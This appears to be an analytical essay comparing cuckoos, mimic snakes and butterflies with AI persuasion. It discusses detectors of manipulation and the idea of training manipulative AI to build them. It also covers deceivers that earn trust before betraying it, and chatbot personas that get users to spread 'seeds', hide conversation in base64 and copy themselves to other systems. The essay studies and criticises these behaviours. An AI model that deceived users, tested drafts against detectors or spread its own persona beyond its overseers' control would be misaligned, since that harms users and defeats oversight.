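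The warblers' learning is also narrow. Female common cuckoos are usually grey, which makes them look like sparrowhawks, but some are bright reddish brown. In a 2012 experiment summarised by the University of Cambridge, Thorogood and Davies placed model cuckoos of one colour or the other at neighbouring nests. Warblers that had watched their neighbours mob one colour increased their mobbing only of that colour. As one kind of cuckoo becomes common, the local warblers become alert to it, and the other kind has a better chance of going unnoticed.

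Public alerts about scams could easily have the same weakness. An alert about texts from a fake parcel company may leave people unprepared for a fake tax office. A more general alert would describe what the deceptions have in common, such as an unexpected request for money with a reason to tell nobody. But an alert that is too general will cause false alarms, much as prinias attack harmless bishops because they look like cuckoo finches. The best alerts probably describe a feature that a fraudster would find hard to give up, such as the request for money, rather than one that is quick to change, such as the company's name.

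Warnings may also work best when people then meet something suspicious themselves. In their 2016 experiments, Thorogood and Davies varied whether 82 pairs of reed warblers encountered a model cuckoo at their own nest, on a neighbour's territory, in both places or in neither. They played recordings of mobbing calls with the models on neighbours' territories, and later painted spots on one of each pair's eggs. Egg rejection rose only among pairs that had encountered the model in both places.

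In a second experiment, with 32 pairs, those that saw one cuckoo at their own nest and one at a neighbour's rejected eggs more often than those that saw two at their own nest, so the effect didn't come just from meeting a cuckoo twice. Thorogood and Davies suggest that the neighbours' alarm makes it more likely that the hawk-like bird at the nest is a cuckoo. The alarm also gives cuckoos a reason to be secretive, because one noisy encounter can put several nests on guard. A bank could apply this by repeating an alert when a customer is about to pay a new recipient, instead of relying on an email from the month before.

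Birds share alarms across species. *Learned use of an innate sound-meaning association in birds* (Feeney, Kennerley and colleagues, 2025) reports that 21 host species, separated by about 53 million years of evolution, make similar whining calls at their brood parasites. Birds that hear the call come quickly without having to learn what it means, but they do have to learn when to make it. Hosts respond equally to the calls of species from other continents. For people, the closest equivalent would be a common format for reporting manipulation, which could alert users of one platform to a tactic seen on another.

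Deceivers also have reason to fake an alarm that everyone trusts. The drongo steals food by copying the warnings that other species rely on, and fraudsters pose as a bank's fraud department. An alert is safer if people can act on it without using anything it contains, for example by closing the message and ringing a number they already have.

### AI tools on the target's side

A reed warbler has no helper to inspect its eggs, but people can use one AI system to examine what another tells them, most obviously by checking its claims. An AI persuader can make more claims in one conversation than most people would look up, but software could check them all in the background.

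A tool could also flag manipulative techniques, such as false urgency or a word that changes its meaning halfway through an argument. A flag multiplies the odds of deception by h/f, where h is the tool's hit rate and f is its false-alarm rate. How much it should worry the user therefore also depends on how common deception is. If a technique is three times as common in deceptive conversations as in honest ones, and 1 conversation in 100 is deceptive, a flag raises the odds of deception from 1:99 to 3:99. The conversation is still about 97% likely to be honest.

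| Tool | Chance that a flagged conversation is deceptive, if 1 in 100 are | The same, if 1 in 5 are |
|---|---|---|
| Weak flag (h/f = 3) | 3% | 43% |
| Strong flag (h = 0.9, f = 0.05, so h/f = 18) | 15% | 82% |

Even the strong flag would be wrong more than five times out of six in ordinary use, and people might soon ignore it. It would be far more useful on conversations that are risky to begin with, such as those that strangers start about money. Besides helping the user, early defence could therefore make the tool more useful by sorting out which conversations need checking.

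The adviser experiment outlined earlier could test such a tool instead of the warning, as long as it measured what users do after the tool flags something. A detector that is accurate in the laboratory could still leave people no better off if they act on its false alarms or ignore its correct flags.

The tool also has to serve the user's interests. A company that sells both the assistant and the detector may prefer that the detector overlook the assistant's sales tactics. And since the detector is also an AI system that people listen to, a persuader could try to deceive it instead of the user.

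### Practising on manipulative AI

One proposal in AI safety research is to build manipulative AI on purpose to learn how to detect it. Researchers would train one AI system to convince people of both true and false statements. A second system would study its successes and describe each technique clearly enough for a person to recognise it in a text. A third would learn to flag those techniques. The first system would then have to find new techniques that the detector misses, and the cycle would repeat. Of the three systems, the developers would release only the detector. They would also train their public systems not to use the techniques already described.

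The true statements matter because some persuasive techniques work equally well for truth and falsehood, while others, such as pointing to evidence the listener can check, work better for truth. If the detector learns the difference, an honest system benefits from using the second kind, and a system that avoids it looks more suspicious. The procedure is also meant to produce defences sooner, since defenders would see a new tactic in the laboratory before anyone encountered it outside.

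The most serious objection is that the research would produce a manual for manipulation. Criminals, advertisers and political campaigns could use the same list of techniques, and teaching the public to resist a technique means describing it. Everyone without the training or the detector would be exposed in the meantime, and nobody knows whether resisting these techniques is easier to learn than using them. Critics compare the work to experiments that make viruses more dangerous in order to prepare for them. The persuader might also manipulate the researchers studying it.

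How much this matters depends on what the research would find. Some of the knowledge is already public, including the reward-model training described earlier, so studying how to detect the output of systems trained that way would reveal little new. Research that uncovers unknown techniques is more dangerous. People have probably evolved some resistance to deceivers of roughly human ability, so a technique that overcomes this resistance may be usable only by fraudsters who have a capable AI system.

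A defensible version would start with tactics already in use and keep the most effective new ones confidential, at least until a defence was ready. The researchers could distribute a detector without publishing the list behind it, but a persuader that can run the detector can test drafts until one passes. A cuckoo can't rehearse this way, because she can test an egg only by laying it in a host's nest.

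If everyone used the same detector, a draft that passed once would pass everywhere, and people would be like the imaginary drongos that all lay the same egg. Using a variety of detectors with different blind spots would restore some of the protection that signatures give, as long as the persuader couldn't tell which one a person was using. Developers could also make rehearsal harder by running detectors on their own servers and limiting how many drafts an account can submit, although this would make it harder for outside researchers to check whether the detectors work.

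## Checking which limits on natural deceivers bind AI

Deceivers in nature face some limits that don't depend on how closely their targets inspect them. Mimicry can fail when mimics become too common, and a weak animal may be unable to produce a strong animal's signal. To judge whether similar limits will restrain AI persuaders, we need to know what causes each one and whether that cause also applies to AI.

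### When the model is rare

Harmless kingsnakes in the United States have coloured rings like those of venomous coral snakes. If predators avoid the rings because of coral snakes, the rings should not protect kingsnakes where no coral snakes live. In 2001, David Pfennig, William Harcombe and Karin Pfennig tested this with plasticine snakes, which keep tooth marks. UT Austin's *Snakes faking dangerous colors are protected only in coral snake habitat* (2001) describes about 1,200 replicas at 40 sites in Arizona and the Carolinas.

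The researchers tied a ringed replica, a striped one in the same colours and a plain brown one beside each other. Predators that ignored the pattern would have made a third of their attacks on ringed replicas. According to Endeavors, a University of North Carolina publication, ringed replicas in Arizona received about 13 per cent of attacks where coral snakes lived and about 50 per cent where they didn't.

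Accounts of the Carolina results differ. Endeavors gives 65 per cent for sites outside the coral snake's range. David Pfennig, quoted by Wong in *Snake Study Supports Survival of the Mimics*, puts the figure at about 50 per cent, compared with about 6 per cent inside the range. On either account, the rings were a disadvantage without coral snakes nearby. Pfennig and Mullen (2010) point out in *Mimics without models* that warning colours are conspicuous, so a mimic that has lost its protection is also easy to find.

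Mimics can also lose protection where the model is present but not common enough. In *Frequency dependence shapes the adaptive landscape of imperfect Batesian mimicry*, Finkbeiner, Salazar and colleagues (2018) put out paper copies of two similar butterflies, one presumed toxic and the other its harmless mimic, with 500 copies of each in each country they studied.

| | Ecuador | Costa Rica |
|---|---|---|
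| Toxic butterflies recorded for each mimic | 84 | 1.6 |
| Copies of the toxic butterfly that birds attacked | 2.0% | 6.0% |
| Copies of the mimic that birds attacked | 1.8% | 11.2% |

The Ecuador figures come from only 19 attacks, and the two forests may have different birds. But the Costa Rican result shows that mimicry can fail even when predators still heed the signal. The birds there still tended to avoid the toxic butterfly, apparently because they had learned to tell it from the mimic by a slight difference in the white of the wings.

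Comparisons between places leave room for other explanations, so a long record from one place is useful. *Frequency-dependent Batesian mimicry maintains colour polymorphism in a sea snake population* (Shine, Brown and Goiran, 2022) reports an 18-year survey of harmless sea snakes in New Caledonia. Each of the three colour forms gained more new snakes in years when it was unusually rare, and fewer when it was unusually common.

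How common a mimic can become depends on how much a mistake harms the predator. With the earlier figures for wasps and flies, a bird that can't tell the two apart should attack only if there are more than ten flies for every wasp. If the mimicked animal can kill the predator, mimics could outnumber it by far more.

This may explain why coral snakes support so many imitators. In *Coral snakes predict the evolution of mimicry across New World snakes*, Davis Rabosky, Cox and colleagues (2016) divided the Americas into a grid and found that mimics outnumbered coral snakes in 70 per cent of the squares where coral snakes occur. They also cite an early experiment in which mealworm mimics still benefited when they outnumbered bitter-tasting mealworms nine to one.

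Mimics can persist where the model is absent. In 10 of the 12 North American examples that Pfennig and Mullen list, the mimic's range extends beyond its model's. Some birds avoid ringed patterns without learning to, and others migrate from places where the model lives. The model may also have disappeared too recently for predators to adjust. PBS's *How the Kingsnake Is Still Fooling Predators into Thinking It’s Venomous* reports that nobody has seen a coral snake in the Sandhills since 1960, yet the kingsnakes there have come to resemble it more closely.

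### When AI text outnumbers human text

AI text is common enough to raise the same question about writing. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24 per cent of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share had been growing by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

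*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found signs of AI authorship on 10 per cent of English-language pages in July 2026, but on over a third of those published since ChatGPT's release. The study used one of the same detectors as Visokay and colleagues but didn't correct for its errors. Among new English-language articles, the AI share has stayed at around half since early 2025, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), which used data from the marketing firm Graphite. Graphite put the share at 49.9 per cent in the first quarter of 2026.

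So AI text doesn't yet outnumber human text on the web, although it is now about as common among new articles. But the ratio of deceptive to honest messages among those that readers treat alike should matter, rather than who wrote them, and none of these surveys measured it. An AI-written page that gives a shop's correct opening hours, for example, does readers no harm and gives them no reason to distrust the next page.

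Frequency dependence could restrain AI persuaders that pose as people. The covert accounts on r/ChangeMyView claimed to be trauma counsellors and assault survivors, and such claims would persuade less if readers came to expect most of them to be false. Readers would then distrust real counsellors and survivors too, unless they could distinguish them from the impostors, as the Costa Rican birds distinguished the butterflies.

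Even this restraint depends on readers finding out that they were deceived, which they may never do. Invented identities could therefore become common without readers becoming more suspicious, or readers could become suspicious only years later, as predators in the Sandhills may.

The need to stay rare relative to the original, which limits natural mimics, hardly applies to a chatbot that is openly an AI system, because it isn't posing as a human. An AI label also made no meaningful difference to persuasion in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment.

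AI text is also unevenly spread. Visokay and colleagues put its share at 27.5 per cent on the sites with the fewest important links to them and 11.6 per cent on the most central ones. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of it on only about 1 per cent of US government and university pages. If people learn which kinds of site to trust, a deceptive page would benefit most from appearing where deception is still rare, as the butterfly mimic was safest in Ecuador. But it is difficult to get a page onto a government site, so keeping deception off these sites depends partly on who controls what they publish.

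### How costs keep signals honest

A red deer stag in poor condition struggles to keep roaring at a fast rate, so its rivals can learn something about its strength by listening. Biologists call this kind of roaring a costly signal. Economists use the same idea to explain why employers consider qualifications that are hard to get.

The signal stays honest because producing it takes more effort for some signallers than others. Suppose a tailored job application is worth an extra $20 on average to whoever sends it. Writing one takes $10 worth of effort for a skilled programmer, who understands the job at once, and $30 worth for an unskilled one. Only the skilled programmer will write one, so the employer can treat a tailored application as evidence of skill. If AI reduces the effort to $1 for both, both will send one and the employer will learn nothing from it. Demanding a longer application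 won't help if AI can write that for $1 as well.

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied what happened to this signal on Freelancer.com, where programmers apply for small jobs with a short proposal and a price. They used an AI system to score each proposal from 0 to 18, giving the most weight to how closely it addressed the job. They also used click records to estimate how long applicants had spent on each proposal.

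Before ChatGPT, applicants who spent longer on their proposals tailored them better. Among applicants who were hired, those who had spent longer were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Employers therefore learned something useful from the proposals and acted on it.

| | Before ChatGPT | After 26 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average proposal score | 5.16 | 7.50 |
| Price cut that would help an applicant as much as a one-standard-deviation better proposal | $25.67 | $14.85 |
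| Price cut that would help as much as a one-standard-deviation better reputation | $27.96 | $46.24 |

Proposals written with the platform's own AI tool scored 11.88 on average, and those that took applicants longer tended to score lower. A high score no longer predicted a five-star result, but more time spent on the application still did. Careful applicants were therefore still a better choice, but employers could no longer recognise them by their writing.

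Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which proposals carried no information. Employers in the simulation hired the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. In the real market, employers still gave tailored proposals some weight.

The growing value of reputation suggests that employers turned to records of completed jobs, which AI couldn't write for applicants. Newcomers also made up a larger share of applicants than before, which may explain part of the change. Either way, employers relied less on good writing, which hurt able newcomers who had no other way to stand out.

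The applicants in this study were people using AI, and many were probably honest, but the result applies to any AI persuader that benefits from appearing to have made an effort. A long personal letter to a politician used to show that at least one voter cared enough to write it. AI removes the effort that limited this kind of deception, and readers can restore that limit only by asking for something still hard to produce, such as a meeting or a long public record.

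However, animals sometimes keep responding to signals that take little effort to make, as babblers do with drongo alarms. People may likewise keep reading text that takes little effort to produce if enough of it is useful.

A signal that takes little effort to send can also stay honest if liars are punished. If a false claim earns a seller $100 and investigators catch one such claim in five, lying is profitable on average unless the fine is above $500. Governments can fine operators who use AI to persuade people deceptively, but only if they can find them. Punishing an anonymous account does little to deter an owner who can replace it in minutes.

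### The cost of being heard

A persuader also has to get someone's attention, and most experiments skip this step by paying people to take part. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tried to include it. In two survey experiments with 10,417 participants, they found chatbots about as persuasive as campaign videos. They then estimated the cost of changing one voter's mind outside a survey by dividing the cost of reaching a person by the chance of persuading them.

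To estimate the cost of persuasion by chatbot, the researchers bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that invited people to talk to one. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations, or $3.68 per conversation including about 5 cents of computing. If a conversation has a lasting effect of 5 percentage points, as in the first experiment, the cost is $3.68/0.05, or about $74 per persuaded voter. Offering people $1 to talk reduced this to $53, and recruiting them from a survey platform reduced it to $48.

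The comparison figure for video advertisements was $100, but it depends on a very uneven assumption. Chen and colleagues assumed that advertisements keep only 1 per cent of their measured effect outside the survey, while chatbots keep all of theirs. They had asked 12 experts about advertisements, and 1 per cent was the lowest answer. The median was 14 per cent. Using the median changes the result:

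| Share of the measured effect that survives outside the survey | Cost per voter, advertisements | Cost per voter, chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements 1%, chatbots 100% | $100 | $48–74 |
| Advertisements 14%, chatbots 100% | $7 | $48–74 |
| Both 14% | $7 | About $340–530 |

Advertisements are cheaper than all three chatbot methods if they keep more than about 2 per cent of their effect, even if the chatbots keep all of theirs. The study is therefore poor evidence that chatbots are the cheaper way to win votes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbots' effect, because their survey participants engaged more readily than people who came from the Meta advertisements.

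The experiment is better evidence that recruiting listeners is hard. Of 8,253 people who saw the offer of $1, only 73 (under 1 per cent) sent the chatbot at least two messages. At that rate, showing the offer to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes.

More persuasive AI systems would reduce the cost per persuaded voter. If the same number of conversations persuaded twice as many people, that cost would halve. Some newer systems have had larger effects than those Chen and colleagues tested. But however good its arguments are, a system can only persuade people who agree to talk to it.

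Companies that run a popular assistant don't have to recruit an audience. According to Bestvater and colleagues, around half of US adults use chatbots, and 24 per cent use them daily. Even so, the covert chatbot in the eight-week experiment had little effect on political views, perhaps because the subject seldom came up. The difficulty of reaching people therefore restrains a shop whose customers ask its assistant what to buy much less than it restrains a campaign that has to find listeners.

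### Disliked but not refused

People's dislike of AI outreach could make access harder still. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to name an issue they cared about. Each person then read about a campaign on the other side of that issue that wanted to talk with them. The descriptions varied in whether a person or an AI chatbot would talk to them, and whether the aim was to inform or to persuade.

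On 7-point scales, people rated AI outreach as less acceptable than human outreach, by 0.58 points in the United States and 0.55 in Britain. They also thought worse of the organisation behind it, by 0.55 and 0.48 points. But their stated willingness to take part barely changed. It rose 0.02 points in one country and fell 0.03 in the other, and neither change was statistically significant.

The participants only imagined being invited, and people may not act as they say they would. Still, the results show no sign that using AI puts people off a first conversation. In Britain, people who usually avoid talking about politics responded relatively better to the chatbot, so AI might reach some people whom human canvassers can't.

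The loss of goodwill matters most to an organisation with a reputation to protect. A political party may decide that a few extra votes aren't worth the resentment, but a foreign government running false accounts needn't worry about resentment unless somebody exposes it. Dislike of AI outreach may therefore discourage open campaigns while giving others a reason to hide their use of AI.

### One system for every target

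A cuckoo's egg can have only one pattern, so an egg that looks more like one host's eggs often looks less like another's. Suppose, hypothetically, that an egg matching host A's survives in 80 per cent of A's nests but only 10 per cent of B's, while a compromise egg survives in 30 per cent of both. A cuckoo that can find A's nests does far better with the specialised egg.

Cuckoos' specialisation protects hosts in two ways. A species that no cuckoo lineage has specialised in gets few well-matched eggs. When a host becomes good at rejecting cuckoo eggs, the lineage that depends on it declines, because its eggs are no use in other hosts' nests.

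An AI system can write its message after learning who its audience is, so it doesn't have to compromise between audiences. In Chen and colleagues' second experiment, one AI system argued for liberal positions on immigration and transgender rights and a conservative position on the minimum wage. It was about as persuasive as the campaign advertisements, which had to be different for each issue.

This lack of specialisation favours AI persuaders. If pensioners become wary of an investment fraud, the operator can use the same system on students the next day, whereas a cuckoo lineage can't change hosts that quickly. Protecting one group may even increase attempts on others.

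It also creates a weakness, because messages from a few widely used systems tend to share stylistic habits. For example, Bestvater and colleagues report that em dashes have become about twice as frequent on recently published web pages since 2023. A detector that learns such habits can recognise AI text on almost any subject.

AI-text detectors work better in some languages than in others. One that Visokay and colleagues tested caught only about 15 per cent of the AI text in a benchmark of languages other than English, so they used it only on English pages. If an AI persuaded well in a language where detectors work poorly, speakers of that language would be less protected. Even a perfect detector of AI authorship wouldn't show whether the text was deceptive.

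### Control over how the deceiver is made

Reed warblers can't breed a less convincing cuckoo, but the developers of an AI system can test how it behaves when lying would help it follow its instructions, and retrain or withdraw it if they dislike the result. In Costello and colleagues' conspiracy experiment, requiring the system to make accurate claims made it much worse at promoting conspiracies.

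The defenders' greatest advantage over any host bird may be that a change to an AI system running on the developer's servers affects all its users at once. Teaching people to resist a tactic means reaching them one by one, and some will forget.

The advantage depends on what the people in control want. The reward-model training described earlier used the same kind of control to make systems more persuasive. A company that profits from its assistant's hidden sales advice has little reason to remove it, so lawmakers may have to create one.

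Developers have the least control over systems that anyone can download. They can publish a safer version but can't recall the copies people already have, and users can train those copies further, perhaps with the same reward-model method.

### Planning ahead

Natural selection can't favor a loss now for the sake of a later gain. The chance of doing better in the eleventh generation wouldn't preserve a cuckoo lineage through ten bad ones. An operator or an AI system with a plan can accept an early loss for a later gain, for example by giving accurate help for months and then misleading the user once, when a lot of money is at stake.

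The calculation can strongly favour the deceiver. Chen and colleagues report a computing cost of 5 cents per conversation, so 50 honest conversations would cost $2.50. If the deception that follows works one time in ten, the plan is profitable whenever a success is worth more than $25. The user would also have less reason to suspect deception, because the system's record of honesty would be real.

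There is little evidence so far on how well this works. Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust them, but they tested only single conversations. In the eight-week experiment, the chatbot argued whenever the subject came up instead of waiting to influence one decision. An experiment could vary how long an adviser is reliable before it recommends a worse option, and measure how many people follow that advice.

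Planning favours the deceiver, and it undermines reputation, a defence that did well on Freelancer.com. A deceiver that plans ahead can build a good reputation and betray trust later, so a good reputation is strong evidence of honesty only if a deceiver would lose more by building it than it would gain from the betrayal.

### Persuading with the truth

An AI persuader can often succeed by being honest, unlike a cuckoo's egg, which fails if the host recognizes it. Most of the claims that fact-checkers examined in the persuasion experiments were accurate. Persuasion through accurate claims is good for people when the system gives them a fair account.

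True statements can also give a false impression. Suppose 10 of 20 sound studies of a policy favour it. A system that describes only those 10 makes the evidence look unanimous, though every claim would pass a fact-check. On Searcy and Nowicki's view, leaving out the other studies usually wouldn't count as deceit, even though it leaves the reader misinformed.

A defence that looks only for false claims will therefore miss this kind of persuasion. A reader would do better to ask for opposing evidence, preferably from a source that doesn't share the persuader's goal. A second AI system could supply it quickly without having to detect a lie by the first.

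### When the target wants to talk

Many people seek out chatbots, whereas host birds do not seek out cuckoos. A person who has asked for help may be less guarded than someone who receives an unexpected call.

But people who choose a conversation can also shape it. Unlike a warbler judging an egg, they can ask where a claim comes from. They can also put the same question to another assistant or end the conversation. Developers of honest assistants could also benefit if users leave the systems that mislead them.

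Users seem unlikely to leave while the deception stays hidden, since most of Sabour and colleagues' participants thought well even of advisers that were working against them. Users would need some outside sign that an adviser was misleading them, such as an independent test of its recommendations.

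## Making predictions that can fail

We can always find an animal comparison to explain what has already happened. If people get better at spotting deceptive chatbots, they resemble host birds that learned to reject a parasite's eggs, and if they don't, they resemble hosts that keep feeding the parasite's chick. An analogy that fits either result doesn't help anyone who has to act before the result is known. An analogy becomes more trustworthy when it correctly predicts something we wouldn't otherwise have expected.

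How much a correct prediction should count depends on how likely it was anyway. The odds that the analogy is a good guide change by the factor

P(result if the analogy is a good guide) / P(result if it isn't).

Nearly everyone expects fraudsters to try new tricks next year, so predicting it barely tests the analogy. If the prediction has a 0.99 probability of coming true when the analogy holds and 0.97 when it doesn't, a correct prediction multiplies the odds that the analogy holds by only 1.02. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2, a correct prediction triples the odds, and a wrong one halves them (0.4/0.8).

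Few writers have made predictions of the second kind about AI persuasion. The most specific are about chatbot characters that get their users to spread them.

### Personas that users spread

A persona is the character an AI system adopts in conversation. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes a wave of personas that began around April 2025, when many GPT-4o users reported that their chatbot had "awakened". Lopez called them Spiral Personas because spirals were a major theme in their writing. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* cites a Reddit post about a chatbot called Nexis, in which Nexis claims to have written the post.

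Many of these users later started a project with their persona. Some published "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in somebody else's chatbot. Others made "spores", files for re-creating a particular persona, or set up online communities. Many also posted long manifestos, often meant to end up in the training data of future AI systems. Like a chain letter, this kind of text spreads by getting people to copy it.

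Lopez found all this by reading hundreds of public accounts, and perhaps thousands, mostly on Reddit, without using an AI assistant in case it distorted the results. This method is good for discovering a pattern but poor for measuring how common it is, because it misses people who never post about their chatbot. Lopez also had no comparison group of ordinary GPT-4o users. Lopez reports that heavy cannabis use and an interest in mysticism were among the strongest predictors, but they might partly predict who posts about such things on Reddit.

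The label "parasitic" is also disputable. Lopez applied it to most of the personas, mainly because they reinforced their users' false beliefs, but noted that many cases seemed benign and that psychosis was the exception. One commenter replied that users who believe they are helping a sentient being in trouble may be misguided altruists, and that we can't explain how the personas spread without knowing what their users believe.

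Lopez identified about 10,000 cases in 2025 across five platforms, according to Loupia's *Le « spiralisme », cette croyance née autour des chatbots d'IA* (2026). TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* reports that about 30 per cent of the personas CivAI tracked later organised a project. Lopez had earlier called such projects a very consistent development, but reading the most conspicuous accounts may have made the projects look more typical than they were.

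### How the route of spread affects harm

In *Persona Parasitology*, Douglas (2026) asked what would follow if these personas behaved like parasites. On this account, the parasite is the pattern of information that passes between people and AI systems, and the persona is only a symptom. A friendly persona could therefore belong to a pattern that seriously harms users.

Virulence is the harm a parasite does to its host. A parasite that takes more from its host may spread faster, but it may also disable the host sooner. Suppose a mild strain infects 0.1 new hosts a day for 100 days, and a harsh strain infects 0.3 a day but disables its host after 20 days. The mild strain infects 10 new hosts and the harsh one only 6.

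Now suppose the parasite also survives in water and keeps infecting others at the same rate for 60 days after its host has stopped moving. The mild strain then infects 0.1 × 160 = 16 new hosts, and the harsh strain infects 0.3 × 80 = 24. The harsh strain now does better because it depends less on a host that can move.

Douglas applied this reasoning to four routes by which a persona might spread:

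| Route | What the pattern needs from the person | Expected harm to people |
|---|---|---|
| A long private relationship | To keep coming back | Low |
| Posts on forums | To stay well enough to post | Can be higher |
| Text that enters training data | To upload it | Can be highest |
| Messages between AI systems | Nothing | No selection against it |

Three parasitologists read the post and found it broadly sensible, but the analogy is loose in places. A long private relationship sustains a persona without passing it to anyone else, unless each new chat with the same person counts as a new infection. Douglas notes that a user's breakdown might attract attention on forums and so help the pattern spread. Douglas also cites the cuckoo as a generalist that adapts its strategy to the target, although each female lays only one type of egg.

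### Four predictions and the evidence so far

Douglas predicted that distinct strains would appear within about a year, each suited to one route of spread. Some would sustain long relationships, while others would burn out quickly, and strains suited to Reddit would differ from those suited to Discord. The prediction would be in doubt if the phenomenon still looked uniform in late 2026, or if the same personas were spreading by several routes at once. Douglas added that if cases stayed rare, there might be too few rounds of selection for the strains to separate in time.

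As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published the data needed to check the prediction. Douglas had posted no follow-up by mid-June. A proper check would sort cases by route at two dates and compare how much they had diverged.

The evidence is fragmentary and hard to interpret. The users Lopez described in 2025 often combined routes, talking privately with a persona for weeks, posting on its behalf and writing for future training data. Brinsa (2026) reports in *A Religion With No Church* that many of the accounts drew little or no engagement, and that some users seemed to be writing more for training data than for living readers. That could be a strain specialising in one route, or just unpopular writing. Pollak, in *Spiralware*, points to an app that offers union with a divine intelligence, which might be a new route.

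A laboratory experiment gives some support to the idea of specialised strains. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) put six AI agents to work on a coding project and gave one of them instructions to spread an idea, such as whale welfare or the supremacy of AI. Another AI system rewrote the instructions over several generations, based on how well each version had spread. Instructions that were bred in a team where the first agent could message everyone spread poorly when it could message only one other agent. The researchers also had to breed new versions for a chain of agents that met briefly in pairs and kept only their files afterwards. However, the researchers did the selecting, and the experiment included no human hosts.

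Douglas also expected personas to converge on features that help them survive transmission, such as seeking continuity, campaigning for AI rights and spreading seeds. Decorative features, such as spirals and alchemical symbols, should be less stable unless they also help the personas spread. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that content in the agent chain often drifted while the spreading continued. One message began as a request for agents to record their stance on AI rights. Several agents later, it still included the instruction to recognise and recruit the next mind, but no longer mentioned rights.

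The style was more stable than the content, with words such as "resonance", "mirrors" and "echoes" recurring in instructions that promoted quite different ideas. AI systems may associate this vocabulary with ideas that spread. TechRepublic reports that Lopez induced similar behaviour in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google system whose training data ended in August 2024, before the wave began. Two personas can therefore resemble each other without one descending from the other, and a survey that found convergence wouldn't show that selection caused it.

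Another prediction was that personas would evade countermeasures within months of developers trying to suppress them. Lopez had already found two personas whose conversation switched to base64, a text encoding that their users presumably couldn't read. But suppression seems to have worked quite well. *Persona self-replication experiment* (2026) describes how OpenAI trained its systems against such personas, then rerouted suspicious conversations to a different system, and finally removed GPT-4o from its chat interface. Users carried personas over to Gemini, Claude and other systems, but the copies were generally poor.

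The same post attributes this outcome to OpenAI's control over its systems, its willingness to act, and the lack of a refuge on other developers' systems. It also reports a laboratory test in which a persona with technical help directed a fairly faithful transfer of itself to other AI systems, so the next wave might be harder to stop.

The wave may not have ended. Loupia's headline, from August 2026, describes a belief that is gaining followers, but the figure of 10,000 cases is for 2025 and can't show growth since then. Sightings would also fall if the personas had become better at hiding. To give this prediction a chance to fail, researchers would have to search private chat logs for the behaviour itself, such as a chatbot asking its user to post something, rather than for spirals.

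Finally, Douglas expected very mild cases of harm to become more common, severe cases to continue and cases in between to become rarer. Douglas was particularly unsure about this prediction, and existing studies can't test it. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyses 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people who reported psychological harm. The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2 per cent of their messages, and 15.5 per cent of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. But a study that recruits people because they were harmed will find no mild cases, and mild cases are the least likely to attract attention online. Testing the prediction would require interviewing a random sample of chatbot users, then repeating the interviews a year or two later.

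In the agent experiment, Papadopoulos and colleagues found that harmful ideas spread less well than benign ones, which weakens the claim that nothing selects against harm to people when AI systems spread ideas among themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted the idea of AI supremacy entirely, and a brief warning made agents almost immune to harmful ideas. Developers' safety training probably explains some of this, and a parasite's environment has no equivalent.

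### Selection, planning or a side effect of training

One reply to Douglas is that an AI system doesn't have to wait for selection. Parasites improve because some variants leave more copies than others, whereas an AI system can predict how its audience will react and tailor its message. The reward model described earlier, which picks the reply most likely to change a person's mind, already does something like this.

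Another commenter on the post doubted that the idea was spreading itself. The commenter thought that training had rewarded GPT-4o for pleasing its users, and that vaguely spiritual talk pleased some of them very much. The commenter's main evidence was that new cases had largely stopped appearing at scale once GPT-4o was gone.

These explanations lead to different forecasts:

| What drives the change | After a countermeasure | Use of several routes |
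|---|---|---|
| Selection among variants | Many failures, then a variant that gets through | Success on one route carries over poorly to others |
| Planning by an AI system or operator | The first new attempt may already avoid it | One planner can use them all |
| A side effect of one system's training | Cases stop when the developer retrains or withdraws the system | Depends on what users choose to do |

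The middle column is the most useful because researchers could date the countermeasure and count the failed attempts that followed. Douglas's later essay *Optimisation* (2026) makes the related argument that planned behaviour tends to carry over to new conditions better than selected behaviour does.

Planning and selection can also act together. A comment on the parasite post compares the spread of personas to human culture, in which people plan but also keep customs that work for reasons nobody understands. An AI system could similarly write a clever seed without knowing which part of it makes people share it. If so, planning would speed up the search for seeds that spread, but selection would still determine much of what survives.

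### A pattern that almost any contest fits

*Synthetic Counteradaptation* (Frisch, Kay and Tomei, 2025) proposed a broader three-step pattern. Something changes (mutation), another party responds (adaptation), and someone counters the response (counteradaptation).

Their main example is the board game Go. In 2016, the AI system AlphaGo surprised experts with its 37th move in the second game against the champion Lee Sedol. Lee won the fourth game with an equally unexpected 78th move, though he lost the match. Later, researchers used AI to find a weakness in other superhuman Go programs and taught amateurs to win by exploiting it.

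They apply the same steps to deepfakes, in a scenario they call speculative. In it, AI systems produce realistic fake images, governments require watermarks on AI-generated material, and attackers learn to erase the watermarks or forge them onto real photographs.

This pattern seems to fit almost any contest. Frisch and colleagues allow the contest to end in stalemate, cycle, make both sides more robust or turn into cooperation. The parties can change too. In the Go example, the amateurs were not responding to Lee on AlphaGo's behalf, and they played against different programs. The pattern clearly excludes only contests in which one party can perfectly predict the other, because that party would choose a first move that could not be countered.

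The pattern is a reasonable way to describe a contest afterwards, but it fits whether watermarks fail or survive every attack and become a standard way to authenticate documents. A prediction that could fail would have to specify a particular watermark, the share of images from which attackers can remove it, and a date.

### Errors that keep recurring

The easiest mistake, described earlier, is choosing an animal because its story ends the way the forecaster wants. A sign of this mistake is a forecast that includes the animal and the outcome but none of the features that produced the outcome.

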